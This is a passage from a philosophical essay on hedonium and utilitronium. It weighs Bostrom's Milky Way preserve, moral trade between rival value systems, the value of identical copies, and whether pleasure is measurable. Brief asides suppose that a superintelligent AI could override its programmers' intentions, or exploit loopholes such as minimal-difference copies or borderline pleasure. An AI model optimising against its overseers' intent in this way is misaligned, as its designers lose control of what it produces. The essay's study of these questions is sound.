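of the total. The true share may be somewhat larger, because the expansion of the universe puts most of the galaxies that astronomers can see out of reach. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), even a ship leaving today at the speed of light could never get to a galaxy that is now more than about 16.6 billion light years away. *A Map of the Universe* gives an estimate of 2 × 10²¹ for the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass. The Milky Way has roughly 200 billion stars, so on these figures it is one part in ten billion. Bostrom's argument works equally well with either number.

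Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer the Milky Way preserve even if sparing the galaxy were morally wrong. It would be wrong if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, because a better act would be possible. Having this preference means not always putting morality first, but Bostrom thinks it is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

He also makes a practical point that a utilitarian can accept. If opposition would leave the morally best plan with no chance, promoting one that is nearly as good may do more good. Suppose total conversion has a 1% chance of happening and conversion with a preserve has a 2% chance. Including the preserve then almost doubles the expected amount of hedonium.

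### Häggström's objection

Häggström asks readers to imagine Bostrom writing the last piece of the AI's program and choosing between the two worlds. The other hundred billion galaxies are full of hedonium in both, so his choice affects only the Milky Way. Perhaps 10²⁴ beings will thrive there for trillions of years if he includes the preserve, compared with perhaps 10⁴⁵ even happier beings for about as long if he doesn't.

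On these figures, choosing the preserve means 10²¹ happier beings never exist for every being who lives in it. Häggström suggests this choice would be far more immoral than anything anyone has ever done on Earth, and asks how making it could be consistent with giving morality great weight. In a footnote, he compares the talk of fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive and well.

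He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and admits that he too might give in to the argument from fractions if the decision were his. He objects only to how Bostrom describes the choice.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, still called the plan an "astonishing compromise". He also explained why people might not get to choose. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and feel compelled to obey, and hedonistic utilitarianism is one of them, a superintelligent AI would convert everyone whatever its programmers had intended. Häggström is sceptical that morality works like this. If it doesn't, the programmers may be able to choose the AI's values, and would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

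### Counting shares and counting beings

Bostrom and Häggström can both be right about the numbers. At 10⁴⁵ beings per galaxy, a hundred billion galaxies of hedonium would hold 10⁵⁶ beings. Keeping the preserve would mean about 10⁴⁵ fewer beings, which is a hundred-billionth of the total but vastly more than the number of people who have ever lived.

A hedonistic total utilitarian has to judge by the absolute loss, because anything that is the same in both worlds adds equally to both totals and cancels out. Judging acts by fractions also gives strange results. One person in seven billion is a larger share of humanity than one galaxy in a hundred billion is of the universe, so a single murder would be about 14 times as bad as preventing 10⁴⁵ happy lives. If astronomers found ten times as many reachable galaxies, sparing the Milky Way would become a tenth as bad, though nothing in the Milky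 Way had changed. If a hundred billion people each claimed one galaxy because one is negligible, no galaxies would be left to convert into hedonium.

Measuring the loss as a fraction of the total makes more sense for a pluralist who thinks the value of bare pleasure levels off, because the absolute loss is then tiny too. But Bostrom's example assumes hedonistic utilitarianism, on which each additional galaxy of hedonium adds as much value as the one before.

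His remark may be easier to defend as a claim about a person's character. A woman with $10 billion might give away all but $10 million. If $5,000 can save a life, the money she keeps could have saved 2,000 people. Their deaths are as bad as any others, yet most people would say she places great weight on morality.

The comparison is too favorable to Bostrom. The woman gives up money she could have enjoyed, while most people would have little use for a hundred billion galaxies. The amount the chooser insists on keeping, about 25 stars for every person now alive, is more revealing. Preserving only the solar system would cut the loss from 10⁴⁵ beings to about 5 × 10³³, and the Sun should keep shining for billions of years. Someone who wanted people to survive but also cared a great deal about the hedonium could ask for much less than a galaxy.

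### An archipelago in a sea of utilitronium

Pearce proposes a similar division, which he calls "theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective". Self-copying probes would fill the reachable universe with utilitronium, except for an island or archipelago of minds living on "gradients of intelligent bliss". Their feelings would vary but never drop below neutral.

Suppose people's feelings now range from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. The feelings of Pearce's islanders might range from 70 to 100. Bad news could take a woman from 95 to 75. She would still feel far better than any human ever has, but she would know from the drop that something was wrong. Pearce thinks intelligence depends on being able to respond to good and bad in this way, so a mind that felt the same perfect bliss whatever happened would lose its critical judgement. He expects the islanders to keep their memories and most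 of their values, and so to avoid the loss of self that puts people off utilitronium. They could also look after the universe around them.

In a post collected in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce asked whether three kinds of utilitarian could agree on such a plan. Classical utilitarians seem to want the hedonium. Negative utilitarians would not mind as long as nobody created any experience worse than neutral. Most preference utilitarians, who count satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, would be indifferent to what happened so far away. Pearce wondered whether this was too optimistic, and joked that nobody "with a sense of the absurd" should propose a pan-galactic policy in a blog post.

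Leaving people alone and converting everything else into hedonium probably wouldn't satisfy everyone. Negative utilitarians would gain nothing from hedonium, and it might malfunction and cause suffering, so they would have a reason to resist unless someone offered them something in return. Preference utilitarians have to count the wishes of people who want their descendants to explore other galaxies, or who think that God's creation should stay as it is. Someone who wouldn't mind the conversion of one rock on the moon might object to converting the Andromeda galaxy. Some preference utilitarians would also want to fill the galaxies with simple minds whose preferences are easy to satisfy.

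Classical utilitarians would also accept a loss by leaving people alone. Pearce recognises that their theory seems to require converting everything, including people and animals. He writes that if he expected a sudden explosion of machine intelligence and didn't much want to become utilitronium, he might regard AI researchers who are classical utilitarians as "a source of severe existential risk".

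### Pluralists who want more than one galaxy

Pluralists have no reason to object to converting lifeless matter as such. Most of them think pleasure is good, so they should prefer a galaxy of hedonium to a galaxy of rock and gas. A pluralist who thinks the Milky Way has room for all the friendship, knowledge and art worth having could accept Bostrom's plan or Pearce's.

Others would object because people could use the matter to build more civilisations. Suppose each new civilisation of friends and scholars adds as much value as the one before. A hundred billion more galaxies could then hold a hundred billion times as much of what the pluralist cares about as the Milky Way can. Bostrom points out that the utilitarian gives up only a hundred-billionth of the possible good by sparing the Milky Way. This pluralist would keep only that fraction of the possible good and lose the rest.

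Some pluralists value things that no civilisation makes. Anyone who thinks a wild, lifeless galaxy is beautiful in itself would regard converting it as destruction, and an astronomer might object to losing nearly everything there is to study. They may not accept payment. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, notes that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they are more willing to trade it for something else they hold sacred.

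Pluralists and many other people would object most strongly if the distant galaxies were inhabited. Converting those galaxies would do to aliens what the guest's button does to human beings, so every argument about killing without consent would apply again. Pearce has "inert matter and energy" in mind, so he would presumably leave inhabited worlds alone, but Bostrom's description exempts only the Milky Way.

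### Dividing the universe by trade

A preserve could also come about through a bargain, without anyone having to be generous. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call such bargains moral trade and use almost exactly this division as an example. In a simpler case, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

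In their cosmic example, most people have ordinary moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The first group turns the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards, while the second takes all the other galaxies. Each gets nearly everything it wants. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) counts a future as "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. This future might pass that test by each group's standards.

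Shulman and Bostrom had already considered a deal like this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), with 99.99% of all resources going to digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being, and 0.01% going to humans. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be at least 90% as good as humans having everything, because even 0.01% is enormous, equal to ten million of Bostrom's hundred billion galaxies.

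Rivals can gain from such a deal even if neither cares about the other's aims. Tomasik compares a deal with a fight for complete control. Suppose two groups are equally likely to win the fight, and each scores 100 if it gets the whole universe and 0 if it gets nothing. By fighting, each can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. If they make a deal instead, the utilitarians give up the Milky Way and score 99.999999999. The table shows how the other group does, depending on what it values.

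| What the other group values | Fighting at even odds | Taking only the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy gives it 90% of what it wants | 50 | 90 |
| Every galaxy matters equally | 50 | 0.000000001 |

A group of the first kind should accept, and so should the utilitarians, even if they agree with Häggström that only absolute numbers count. By refusing, they would keep the chance to turn the Milky Way into hedonium, which would add 10⁴⁵ beings, but they would face an even chance of losing all 10⁵⁶. His objection applies to someone who already controls everything, like the programmer in his story, but not to someone who needs another group's agreement.

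Pluralists who want every galaxy should refuse a deal that leaves people alone and converts everything else, because their appetite for resources doesn't level off. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains from trade are unlikely when this is true of both sides. The two sides might find something that satisfies both, such as beings who are both very blissful and very wise. But if each wants matter in one exact arrangement, a mixture will probably disappoint them both. People with similar values can have less to trade than people with different ones. Two believers who worship different gods can offer each other less than either could offer an environmentalist, and the same would be true of two hedonists with different recipes for hedonium.

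The terms also depend on power. If the common-sense group had a 99% chance of winning a fight, it could expect a score of 99 from fighting and would turn down a deal that gave it 90, so the utilitarians would have to leave it more galaxies. If keeping a million galaxies would raise its score to 99.5, both sides could still gain, since the utilitarians would get 99.999% of the galaxies instead of a 1% chance of all of them. A small minority can therefore end up with nearly the whole universe, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, but only if the majority cares very little about distant galaxies.

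The majority might not stay so easy to please. Forethought's essay warns that people who are already extremely rich may come to want more galaxies in proportion to how many they can get, so a bargain could be much easier to reach early. Tomasik also favours dividing resources before the first probes leave, because it would be hard to check afterwards whether everyone was keeping to the agreement. A message from the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would take about 55 million years to reach its edge.

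### Threats and broken agreements

Groups that can trade can also threaten each other. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Hedonistic utilitarians would be easy to blackmail in this way, because they care about pain wherever it occurs. A group with a few star systems could threaten to fill them with dolorium unless the utilitarians gave up some galaxies. Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, people too decent to make threats themselves could lose most of what they had.

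A few threats could do great damage if carried out. Suppose 95% of the galaxies became hedonium and 5% became dolorium, and a unit of pain counted ten times as much as a unit of pleasure. The total value would be 95 − (10 × 5) = 45, less than half that of a universe of pure hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even at some sacrifice, but they are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that could prevent them.

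Shulman and Bostrom are more hopeful about preventing ordinary cheating, since superintelligent AI might make it possible to write contracts that nobody can break. Without such contracts, the preserve would be in danger. Once the other galaxies were hedonium, the utilitarians would have everything they had bargained for, and converting the Milky Way as well would add another 10⁴⁵ happy beings. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* treats enforcing a good division as harder than describing one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement, though they ask whether it is acceptable to design minds so that they will consent. Hedonium of the kind Bostrom describes could not uphold the agreement, because it doesn't want anything.

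Trade could also never begin. A majority might ban hedonium everywhere, including in galaxies it had no use for. Or power might end up with so few people that some moral views had nobody to bargain for them. If a single person controlled the universe, everyone else would get only what that person chose to give.

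## Does it matter that every experience would be the same?

A utilitarian who bargains for a hundred billion galaxies of hedonium must think the last galaxy is worth as much as the first, although they all contain the same feeling. Many people doubt this, and some dislike hedonium mainly because it would be uniform. But people who complain that a future would be "all the same" may mean any of four things.

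A universe might contain many copies of one experience in separate minds, as when a trillion computers run the same second of bliss. One mind might have the same experience over and over, like a man who relives his wedding day for a million years. People might lead full lives but not differ from one another, like a city of clones who all have the same temperament and tell the same jokes. Or a world might contain only one kind of good, which is what pluralists object to in hedonism.

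A future can contain many copies of the same mind without containing only one kind of good. A city of clones, for example, could have real friendships. Hedonium as Bostrom describes it has both features, since it contains one kind of good in many copies. Whether any single mind would have to repeat the experience depends on how long each mind lasts, which his definition doesn't specify.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, lists a future of almost identical lives among the mistakes that could waste most of humanity's potential. They explain this partly by suggesting that a future's value may be its happiness, autonomy and diversity multiplied together. Multiplying goes too far here, as it did with pleasure and friendship, because a universe with one happy creature has no diversity and would then be worth nothing. If variety matters, it probably matters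 in some other way.

### What a trillion copies are worth

*Replication Ethics*, by the physicist Adrian Kent (2019), describes a case in which copying is the only issue. Alice is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Doctors have just enough time to scan it, and a computer could then run the rest of her life in a rich simulated world. They could run Alice's life N times, or scan N equally admirable patients and run each of their lives once. Every life would be equally good. No run would affect the outside world, and nobody in one run would know about the others. Chance events would turn out the same way in each of Alice's runs, so her lives would match in every detail.

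Running Alice N times would probably take fewer resources, because it requires only one scan. It would also be just as good on the additive view, which the case for pressing assumes, because if one life is worth v, N copies are worth N × v.

Kent considers two ways of denying this. On the stronger view, which he calls replication futility, a second identical Alice adds no value. On the weaker view, replication inferiority, N identical Alices are worth less than N different people. He finds the weaker view hard to resist, because creating a universe with a billion identical Alices seems to him less good than creating one with a billion different people. He would also be happy to learn he would get an extra year of simulated life, but hardly any happier to learn that the same year would be run many times.

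A simple formula for the weaker view makes each copy worth a fixed fraction, d, of the copy before it:

V = v + vd + vd² + … + vdᴺ⁻¹ = v(1 − dᴺ) ÷ (1 − d)

If d is 0, copies add nothing. As d approaches 1, the formula approaches the additive view. The table uses v = 100 and d = 0.5.

| What exists | Additive view | Discounted view |
|---|---|---|
| One blissful life | 100 | 100 |
| Ten identical blissful lives | 1,000 | 199.8 |
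| A trillion identical blissful lives | 100 trillion | about 200 |
| A thousand different lives worth 10 each | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The discounted view favours the thousand modest lives by fifty to one, while the additive view favours the trillion copies by ten billion to one. But the discounted result depends heavily on d. If d is 0.99, the total value of the copies never quite reaches 10,000, however many there are. If d is 0.999, 106 copies are enough to beat the thousand different lives. Someone who thinks a copy is worth only slightly less than an original may therefore still have to prefer hedonium.

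It is also hard to say why copies should be worth less. People value an eleventh orange less than the first because they get tired of oranges. Kent points out that nobody gets tired of copies of Alice, since nobody outside meets them and Alice remembers no other run. He also suggests that it might be unfair to give Alice N lives when N people could have had one each. That may explain some of the reluctance to copy her, but a hedonium mind designed from scratch would not give an extra life to someone who already had one.

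Kent finds some support for the discount in the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that destroys a traveller and builds two replicas. Parfit noted that the replicas would together have twice as many years to live, but still judged the result about as good as ordinary survival. But he was asking what the traveller should think of the result. The second replica would presumably be glad of its own years, and someone adding up the value of the world has to count them too.

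### Do identical brains have separate experiences?

Kent takes seriously the possibility that identical minds would share a single experience, in which case a trillion copies of hedonium would contain no more pleasure than one. If consciousness depends only on what information a system processes, the number of machines doing the processing may make no difference.

Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two identical brains have two experiences. He calls this claim Duplication and its denial Unification. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in terrible pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, and a hedonist has no reason to object. Torture would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere else. In an infinite universe such a copy almost certainly exists, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain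 or pleasure.

Unification would also make a person's consciousness depend on what happens in distant galaxies. A woman's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 this evening, when it enters a state found nowhere else, and stop two minutes later.

On a mailing list in 2008, a contributor named Bruno called the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". The argument does infer a fact about minds from the unwelcome moral results of denying that fact. But Bostrom has another argument that doesn't rely on ethics. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, a few observers will get 3.1 degrees by mistake. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get it if it is correct. If identical experiences merged into one, each possible observation would occur exactly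 once, and astronomers could learn nothing from the number of observers.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined surgeons swapping matching pieces of two identical brains on opposite sides of an operating table until all the matter had changed places. He argued that if you were one of these brains, you would end up on the other side without ever seeming to cross the table, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there were two streams of experience throughout, and that it makes no difference whether we say the brains moved or exchanged their parts.

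Duplication has a strange consequence for anyone trying to maximise pleasure. If an engineer splits every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise, slides insulation into the gap, and pulls the halves apart, the result is two computers and two minds. Bostrom thinks the second mind appeared when the insulation went in, because from then on each half could have computed something different. If the insulation lets some current through, the number of minds may be between one and two, even though nobody feels any difference.

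An AI maximizing total pleasure might therefore add more by insulating its wires than by making any experience feel better. It is odd for the value of a galaxy to depend on insulation, but denying that it does seems to require either accepting Unification or giving copies less weight.

### A trillion copies in pain

A discount for copies is much harder to accept when the copies are suffering. If one tortured mind has a value of −100 and d is 0.5, a trillion identical tortured minds have a value of about −200. Almost nobody would believe that torturing all the others adds only about as much harm as torturing the first.

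Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes a principle that helps explain why. If there were two versions of your brain, and you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were, both minds would deserve equal moral weight. This rules out counting one copy at 100 and the next at 50. A defender of the discount could reply that the copies share the total equally. But then each of the trillion minds would count for one five-billionth of a unit, even though its pain was just as bad as that of a single victim who counted for 100.

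The defender could apply the discount only to pleasure and count all pain in full. Suppose a life contains 100 units of pleasure and 1 unit of pain. As the number of copies grows, the total value of their pleasure levels off at 200, but each copy adds another unit of pain. Three hundred copies are worth about 200 − 300 = −100, though one alone would be worth 99. Hedonium contains no pain, so copies of a very good human life fare worse than hedonium under this version of the discount.

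Subtracting each life's pain from its pleasure before applying the discount avoids that result but creates another. A trillion copies of a life with a balance of 1 would together be worth about 2. If a mild headache in each life lowered its balance to −1, they would together be worth minus one trillion.

It seems more plausible that variety is an additional good. Each copy's pleasure and pain would then count in full, and a varied world would get a bonus. This fits the belief that a copy's suffering is as bad as anyone's, and it gives people a reason to prefer a trillion different pleasures to a trillion identical ones. But the identical ones are still worth 100 trillion units, so a world of a thousand people with modest lives would need an enormous bonus to match them. The value of variety is therefore a better reason to make hedonium varied than to refuse to make it.

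### Pleasures a person has had before

Repetition within one life is a different problem, and hedonists can object to it too. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that only pleasures and pains affect how well a person's life goes, but that a pleasure that contains nothing new adds nothing in itself to the life as a whole.

Bramble is responding to Feldman's story of Porky, a man who spends many years in a pigsty enjoying himself sexually. Porky has no friends and knows nothing interesting, but he never gets hurt, lonely or bored. However long this lasts, it does not seem as good for him as a normal human life. Bramble thinks bodily pleasures quickly become repetitive, while love, learning and art keep producing new ones, because every friend is different and enjoying a Chopin nocturne is nothing like enjoying a Beatles song. Heathwood objected that Porky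 could move to new farms and try other animals, equipment and drugs. Bramble replied that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasures.

Repeated pleasures can still be useful. Drinking the same coffee every morning may cheer Mary up and help her reach new pleasures later. Bramble calls such pleasures "a sort of oil for our joints". He adds that many of them contain something new, such as a different café or a fresh topic of conversation.

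This doesn't account for every cup of coffee. Suppose Mary has ten minutes to live and spends them drinking one last cup, which tastes just as it always has. It can't help her reach any later pleasure, so Bramble has to say it does her no good unless something about it is new. But most people would say she was lucky to have it.

Bramble's theory is still a form of hedonism, because it holds that only pleasure and pain count, so two people with exactly the same pleasures and pains would have equally good lives. But he denies that their value is simply added up. A hedonist who agrees with him can advise Ana not to become a mind that feels one unchanging bliss for a billion years. After she first felt it, the bliss would do nothing more for her, while her ordinary life might still bring her hundreds of new pleasures.

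A designer of hedonium could get around this by making a trillion short-lived minds instead of one lasting mind. The bliss would be new to each of them, and Bramble's claim concerns how well one person's life goes, so it doesn't reduce the total across many lives. If hedonium has no memory, it may be unclear whether a lump of it contains one long life or many brief ones. To reject the short-lived minds as well, the hedonist would have to discount repetition across minds, which brings back the trouble about pain. The same trouble arises within a single life, since a woman's fiftieth identical migraine is surely still bad for her.

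### Boredom and cheap variety

Hedonium could never get bored, since boredom requires memory of what came before. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* explains why someone might still care about novelty. Our ancestors evolved boredom because exploring was useful, but people now value exploring for its own sake. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for the best method and then use it forever. The maker of hedonium would presumably look for the best feeling and then repeat it forever.

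Yudkowsky also tries to say which repetitions matter. He thinks nobody should mind breathing in the same way every day, or using the same general ability to think. But he objects to playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* until the end of time, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. The novelty he wants lies between these extremes, in activities that keep teaching a person something.

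One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that many people happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times, while others need each new *Final Fantasy*. The reader thought the second group's fun would use far more energy and suggested that the two groups split the available resources equally. That seems a fair way to handle a difference in taste, but it leaves little reason to insist that the whole universe be varied. Yudkowsky allows that intelligent aliens might have a different sense of boredom or none, so he is describing a human value and does not expect every mind to share it.

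Kent makes a similar point. Suppose a glitch briefly and slightly changes the colour of one dot in Alice's vision, with no lasting effect. It would be absurd if this turned a worthless copy of her life into a second life of full value. Near-copies must therefore be worth almost as little as exact copies. Otherwise, an AI told that identical lives add nothing would make a trillion lives that each differed by one dot.

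To prevent this, the AI would need a measure of how different two lives are and a rule for turning that difference into value. Kent has no satisfactory rule and sees a danger in looking for one. The song "Little Boxes" mocks doctors, lawyers and business executives who "all look just the same". A careless measure might imply that a million such people were worth less than a million others, and someone could use it to dehumanise a group they disliked. Kent suggests treating any two people now alive as infinitely different, but doubts that this would be right for two worker ants of the same species, and isn't sure about cows or sheep.

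A civilisation that filled the galaxies with ordinary people might also end up repeating experiences. If the range of possible lives is limited, a large enough population must contain some that are nearly alike, though that might take far more people than the galaxies could ever hold.

### If every kind of life already exists

The universe may already contain all the variety that is physically possible. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin derive this from two claims in physics. According to the theory of inflation, the universe once expanded extremely fast, and in nearly all versions of the theory the universe is infinite. Quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of distinct histories in a region of limited size and duration. With infinitely many regions and finitely many histories, every history that has any chance of happening almost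 certainly happens infinitely often.

If so, there are infinitely many people exactly like Ana, some of whom press the button while others refuse. Someone who objects to the button only because the universe would lose a kind of life no longer has a reason to object, since infinitely many civilisations just like ours would remain. Wanting the universe to contain some hedonium is also no reason to press the button, because hedonium already exists if physics allows it to form.

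The additive view also has a problem, because adding a finite amount of happiness to an infinite total doesn't increase it. Knobe and colleagues think utilitarians can adjust their theory. Under such an adjustment, a person acts rightly by making some finite group happier in total without affecting anybody else.

People who value variety could make a similar adjustment. An art collector may treasure a painting because there is no other like it. Knobe and colleagues ask whether it must be the only one in the universe, or whether it is enough that there is no other within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs, vastly farther than astronomers can observe. Most collectors would surely be satisfied with the second. Likewise, a person could refuse to press the button because it would destroy the variety in our part of the universe.

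If variety is good in itself, its location shouldn't matter. It could matter more near us if it is good because people can enjoy it, since nobody can enjoy a painting 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs away. But this suggests that variety is valuable because it improves people's lives, and then the lack of it can't be a further reason to object to a world in which nobody would notice the lack.

Concern for particular people doesn't have this problem. Knobe and colleagues describe a father who runs to comfort his crying daughter. He may believe that infinitely many identical girls are crying elsewhere, but he cares about this one. Ana could likewise refuse to convert Ben, no matter how many copies of him existed.

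### Whether more always adds as much

Moorhouse and MacAskill examine views on which value grows in proportion to resources, so twice as many galaxies can hold twice as much good. On these views, each region adds to the total separately. Some arrangement of matter must then produce the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. The arrangement might be a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a whole planet with a long history.

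Hedonism is not the only view that can lead to a uniform universe. A pluralist who adds up the value of separate civilisations should also find the best one, including its love and science, and copy it everywhere. To avoid this, the pluralist has to let the value of a civilisation depend on what exists elsewhere.

One way to do that is to say that value levels off. Suppose the value of the universe is 100 × G ÷ (G + 1), where G is the number of galaxies full of good things. The total can never reach 100. If every other galaxy is empty, the first one that humanity fills adds 50 and the next adds about 17. But if aliens have already filled 1,000 galaxies, humanity's first adds 0.0000997 and its next adds 0.0000995, which is almost the same.

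Moorhouse and MacAskill think a limit on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference. The universe is probably so large that humanity can affect only a tiny part of it, and over such a small range, value would rise almost in proportion to what humanity adds. Someone who adopted the view that value levels off in order to avoid the pressure to fill every galaxy would still face that pressure.

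Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove similar results for several theories that don't simply add up well-being. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by their average well-being. Suppose a trillion beings exist whatever anyone does, with an average of 5 units each. Adding ten people at 8 units raises the average by an amount proportional to 10 × (8 − 5) = 30, and adding twenty raises it almost exactly twice as much. In practice, the theory adds up how far each new life's well-being exceeds 5. The background population can be large enough without aliens, since Earth alone has had trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects alive at a time.

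Even with these results, discounting identical copies doesn't work like the additive view. If d is 0.5, each new copy is worth half as much as the one before, so if many distant copies already existed, the next one would be worth almost nothing.

A person could instead put the limit on the difference humanity makes and ignore everything beyond humanity's reach. Filling the first few galaxies would then matter much more than filling the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that someone with this view can prefer one gamble even when another gives the universe a better chance of reaching every level of value. That is a strange preference for someone who cares how good the universe is.

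Without that restriction, a pluralist who sets separate limits on the value of pleasure and the value of friendship has to consider alien life. If distant galaxies contain plenty of friendship but little bliss, adding a galaxy of hedonium might be a considerable improvement. If they are already full of hedonium, a few billion friends on Earth would be worth more. Whether Ana should press the button could then depend on what exists in galaxies that nobody on Earth will ever see.

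## Is there a definite quantity of pleasure to maximise?

Every sum so far has used units of pleasure, such as the 60 for Ana and Ben and the 1,000 for hedonium, but nobody has measured pleasure in such units. If there is no fact about how much pleasure a piece of matter contains, then no arrangement of matter contains the most, and the button has nothing definite to make.

For the button to work as described, there has to be a fact about which systems are conscious, since only conscious systems can feel pleasure. It also has to be possible to add pleasures together on a scale of intensity, so that there is a fact about whether ten warm baths contain more pleasure than an hour of ecstasy. And the same scale has to apply to very different minds, because a designer of hedonium would have to compare new kinds of minds with one another and with ours.

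### Water-lovers and life-lovers

Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* investigates which beings deserve moral concern, to help a grantmaking organisation decide how much to care about animals such as chickens and fish. He asks readers to imagine two groups of people who lived before modern science.

The water-lovers hold water sacred. They are sure that rain and lakes count but less sure about muddy ponds. When chemists discover that water is H₂O, most water-lovers know what to value from then on and argue only about odd cases such as heavy water.

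The life-lovers hold life sacred and believe that living things contain a special force. Biologists find no such force, only features such as growth, metabolism, reproduction and self-regulation, in combinations that vary between organisms. Viruses have only some of these features. If anything carbon-based that grows and reproduces counts as alive, so do certain crystals. If a living thing must reproduce without help, the cuckoo yellowjacket wasp doesn't count. The life-lovers split into factions over what counts as alive, and no further discovery can reunite them, because they already agree about the biology.

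Muehlhauser expects that consciousness, like life, will turn out to have no sharp boundary. He finds it hard to believe that a single mutation once gave completely unconscious parents conscious offspring, or that a fetus becomes conscious at one particular moment. He admits he has no conclusive argument for this view.

He also estimated how likely various creatures were to be conscious. He gave one set of figures for consciousness as people usually understand it, from examples such as sensations, vivid emotions and dreams, and another for any kind of consciousness that he would care about morally.

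| | Conscious in the usual sense | Conscious in a way he would care about |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Common fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | under 5% | under 5% |

He calls these numbers made up, but the difference between the columns is informative. Even if scientists could describe everything that happens in a fly's brain, he would still have to decide whether to care about it.

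### Being wrong about one's own feelings

Muehlhauser also accepts illusionism, the view that experiences lack some of the properties they seem to have. A pain seems private, impossible to describe fully, and beyond anything a mechanism could produce. Illusionists think these impressions are mistaken and that scientists should explain why people have them. He compares this to the blind spot. People have no light receptors where the optic nerve leaves the eye, yet they don't notice a gap in what they see. Researchers try to explain why people don't notice the gap, rather than look for a sense in which it isn't there.

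Illusionism in this form doesn't deny that people feel things. One illusionist recalls that as a teenager he sometimes twisted an ankle during a game and noticed nothing for about five seconds, until the pain began. He doesn't know what began at that moment, but he hopes that nothing like it happens to fish. A hedonist can likewise use examples to identify the pain and pleasure they care about.

But illusionism does weaken Rawlette's argument that people know the goodness of pleasure directly. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but sincerely insist that they can see, and may blame their mistakes on dim lighting. People can also be unsure about experiences they are having. A woman picturing the front of her house may be unable to say whether the chimney in her mental image had a colour before somebody asked. These examples make it risky to base a theory of all value on how a feeling seems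 to the person who has it, though they hardly show that someone could be wrong about enjoying a bath.

Muehlhauser suspects, though he says he could easily be wrong, that the processes that make pain seem so mysterious are also part of what makes it matter. Without them, he thinks, all pain might be like the five seconds before he noticed his ankle. If the same is true of pleasure, Bostrom's AI could not simplify a mind as much as planned, because it would have to keep the parts that make the mind misunderstand its own feelings.

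### What hedonism would lose

Hedonism seems simple because it has only one good, pleasure. Suppose an engineer must make as much pleasure as possible from a fixed supply of energy. The energy could run a million tiny circuits that learn from rewards, a thousand minds like a mouse's, or one mind that can notice it is enjoying itself.

If consciousness is like water, the engineer only has to find out which of these systems have it and how much pleasure each one feels. But if consciousness is like life, each system has some of the ingredients and lacks others, and more research will only describe the ingredients in greater detail. The engineer then has to decide which ingredients count, how much each one counts, and whether a lot of one can make up for the lack of another, and what ends up filling the universe will depend on those decisions.

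The instruction to create pleasure is therefore incomplete until somebody adds these decisions. It then becomes a long list of judgements about what to care about, which is what hedonists dislike about pluralism. Nelson prefers hedonism to equally plausible theories because it is simpler, and these added judgements would make that advantage much smaller. The same thought helped change Shlegeris's mind about the button.

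A hedonist can reply that most pluralists need even more judgements. They count pleasure as one good among several, so they need the same judgements about pleasure as well as others about friendship, knowledge and beauty. This is correct, so hedonism is still the simpler theory. But it is now simpler only in having one complicated good instead of several, which is a weaker reason to give up strong convictions about love or freedom.

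The hedonist can also say that vague concepts do little harm, since doctors save lives without deciding whether viruses are alive. But doctors deal mostly with clear cases, while a maximiser has a reason to look beyond them. If a government paid a dollar for every living thing that anyone made, people would fill vats with viruses to collect the money. An AI told to make as much pleasure as possible would likewise look for whatever counted as pleasure and took the fewest resources to make, and that would probably be a borderline case. A cautious hedonist could tell the AI to make only clearly happy minds, but would then have to accept fewer of them.

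### A simple quantity behind a messy brain

A bolder reply is that pleasure only looks complicated. Valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, could be a simple property that looks messy in the brain because the brain evolved to have many special-purpose parts.

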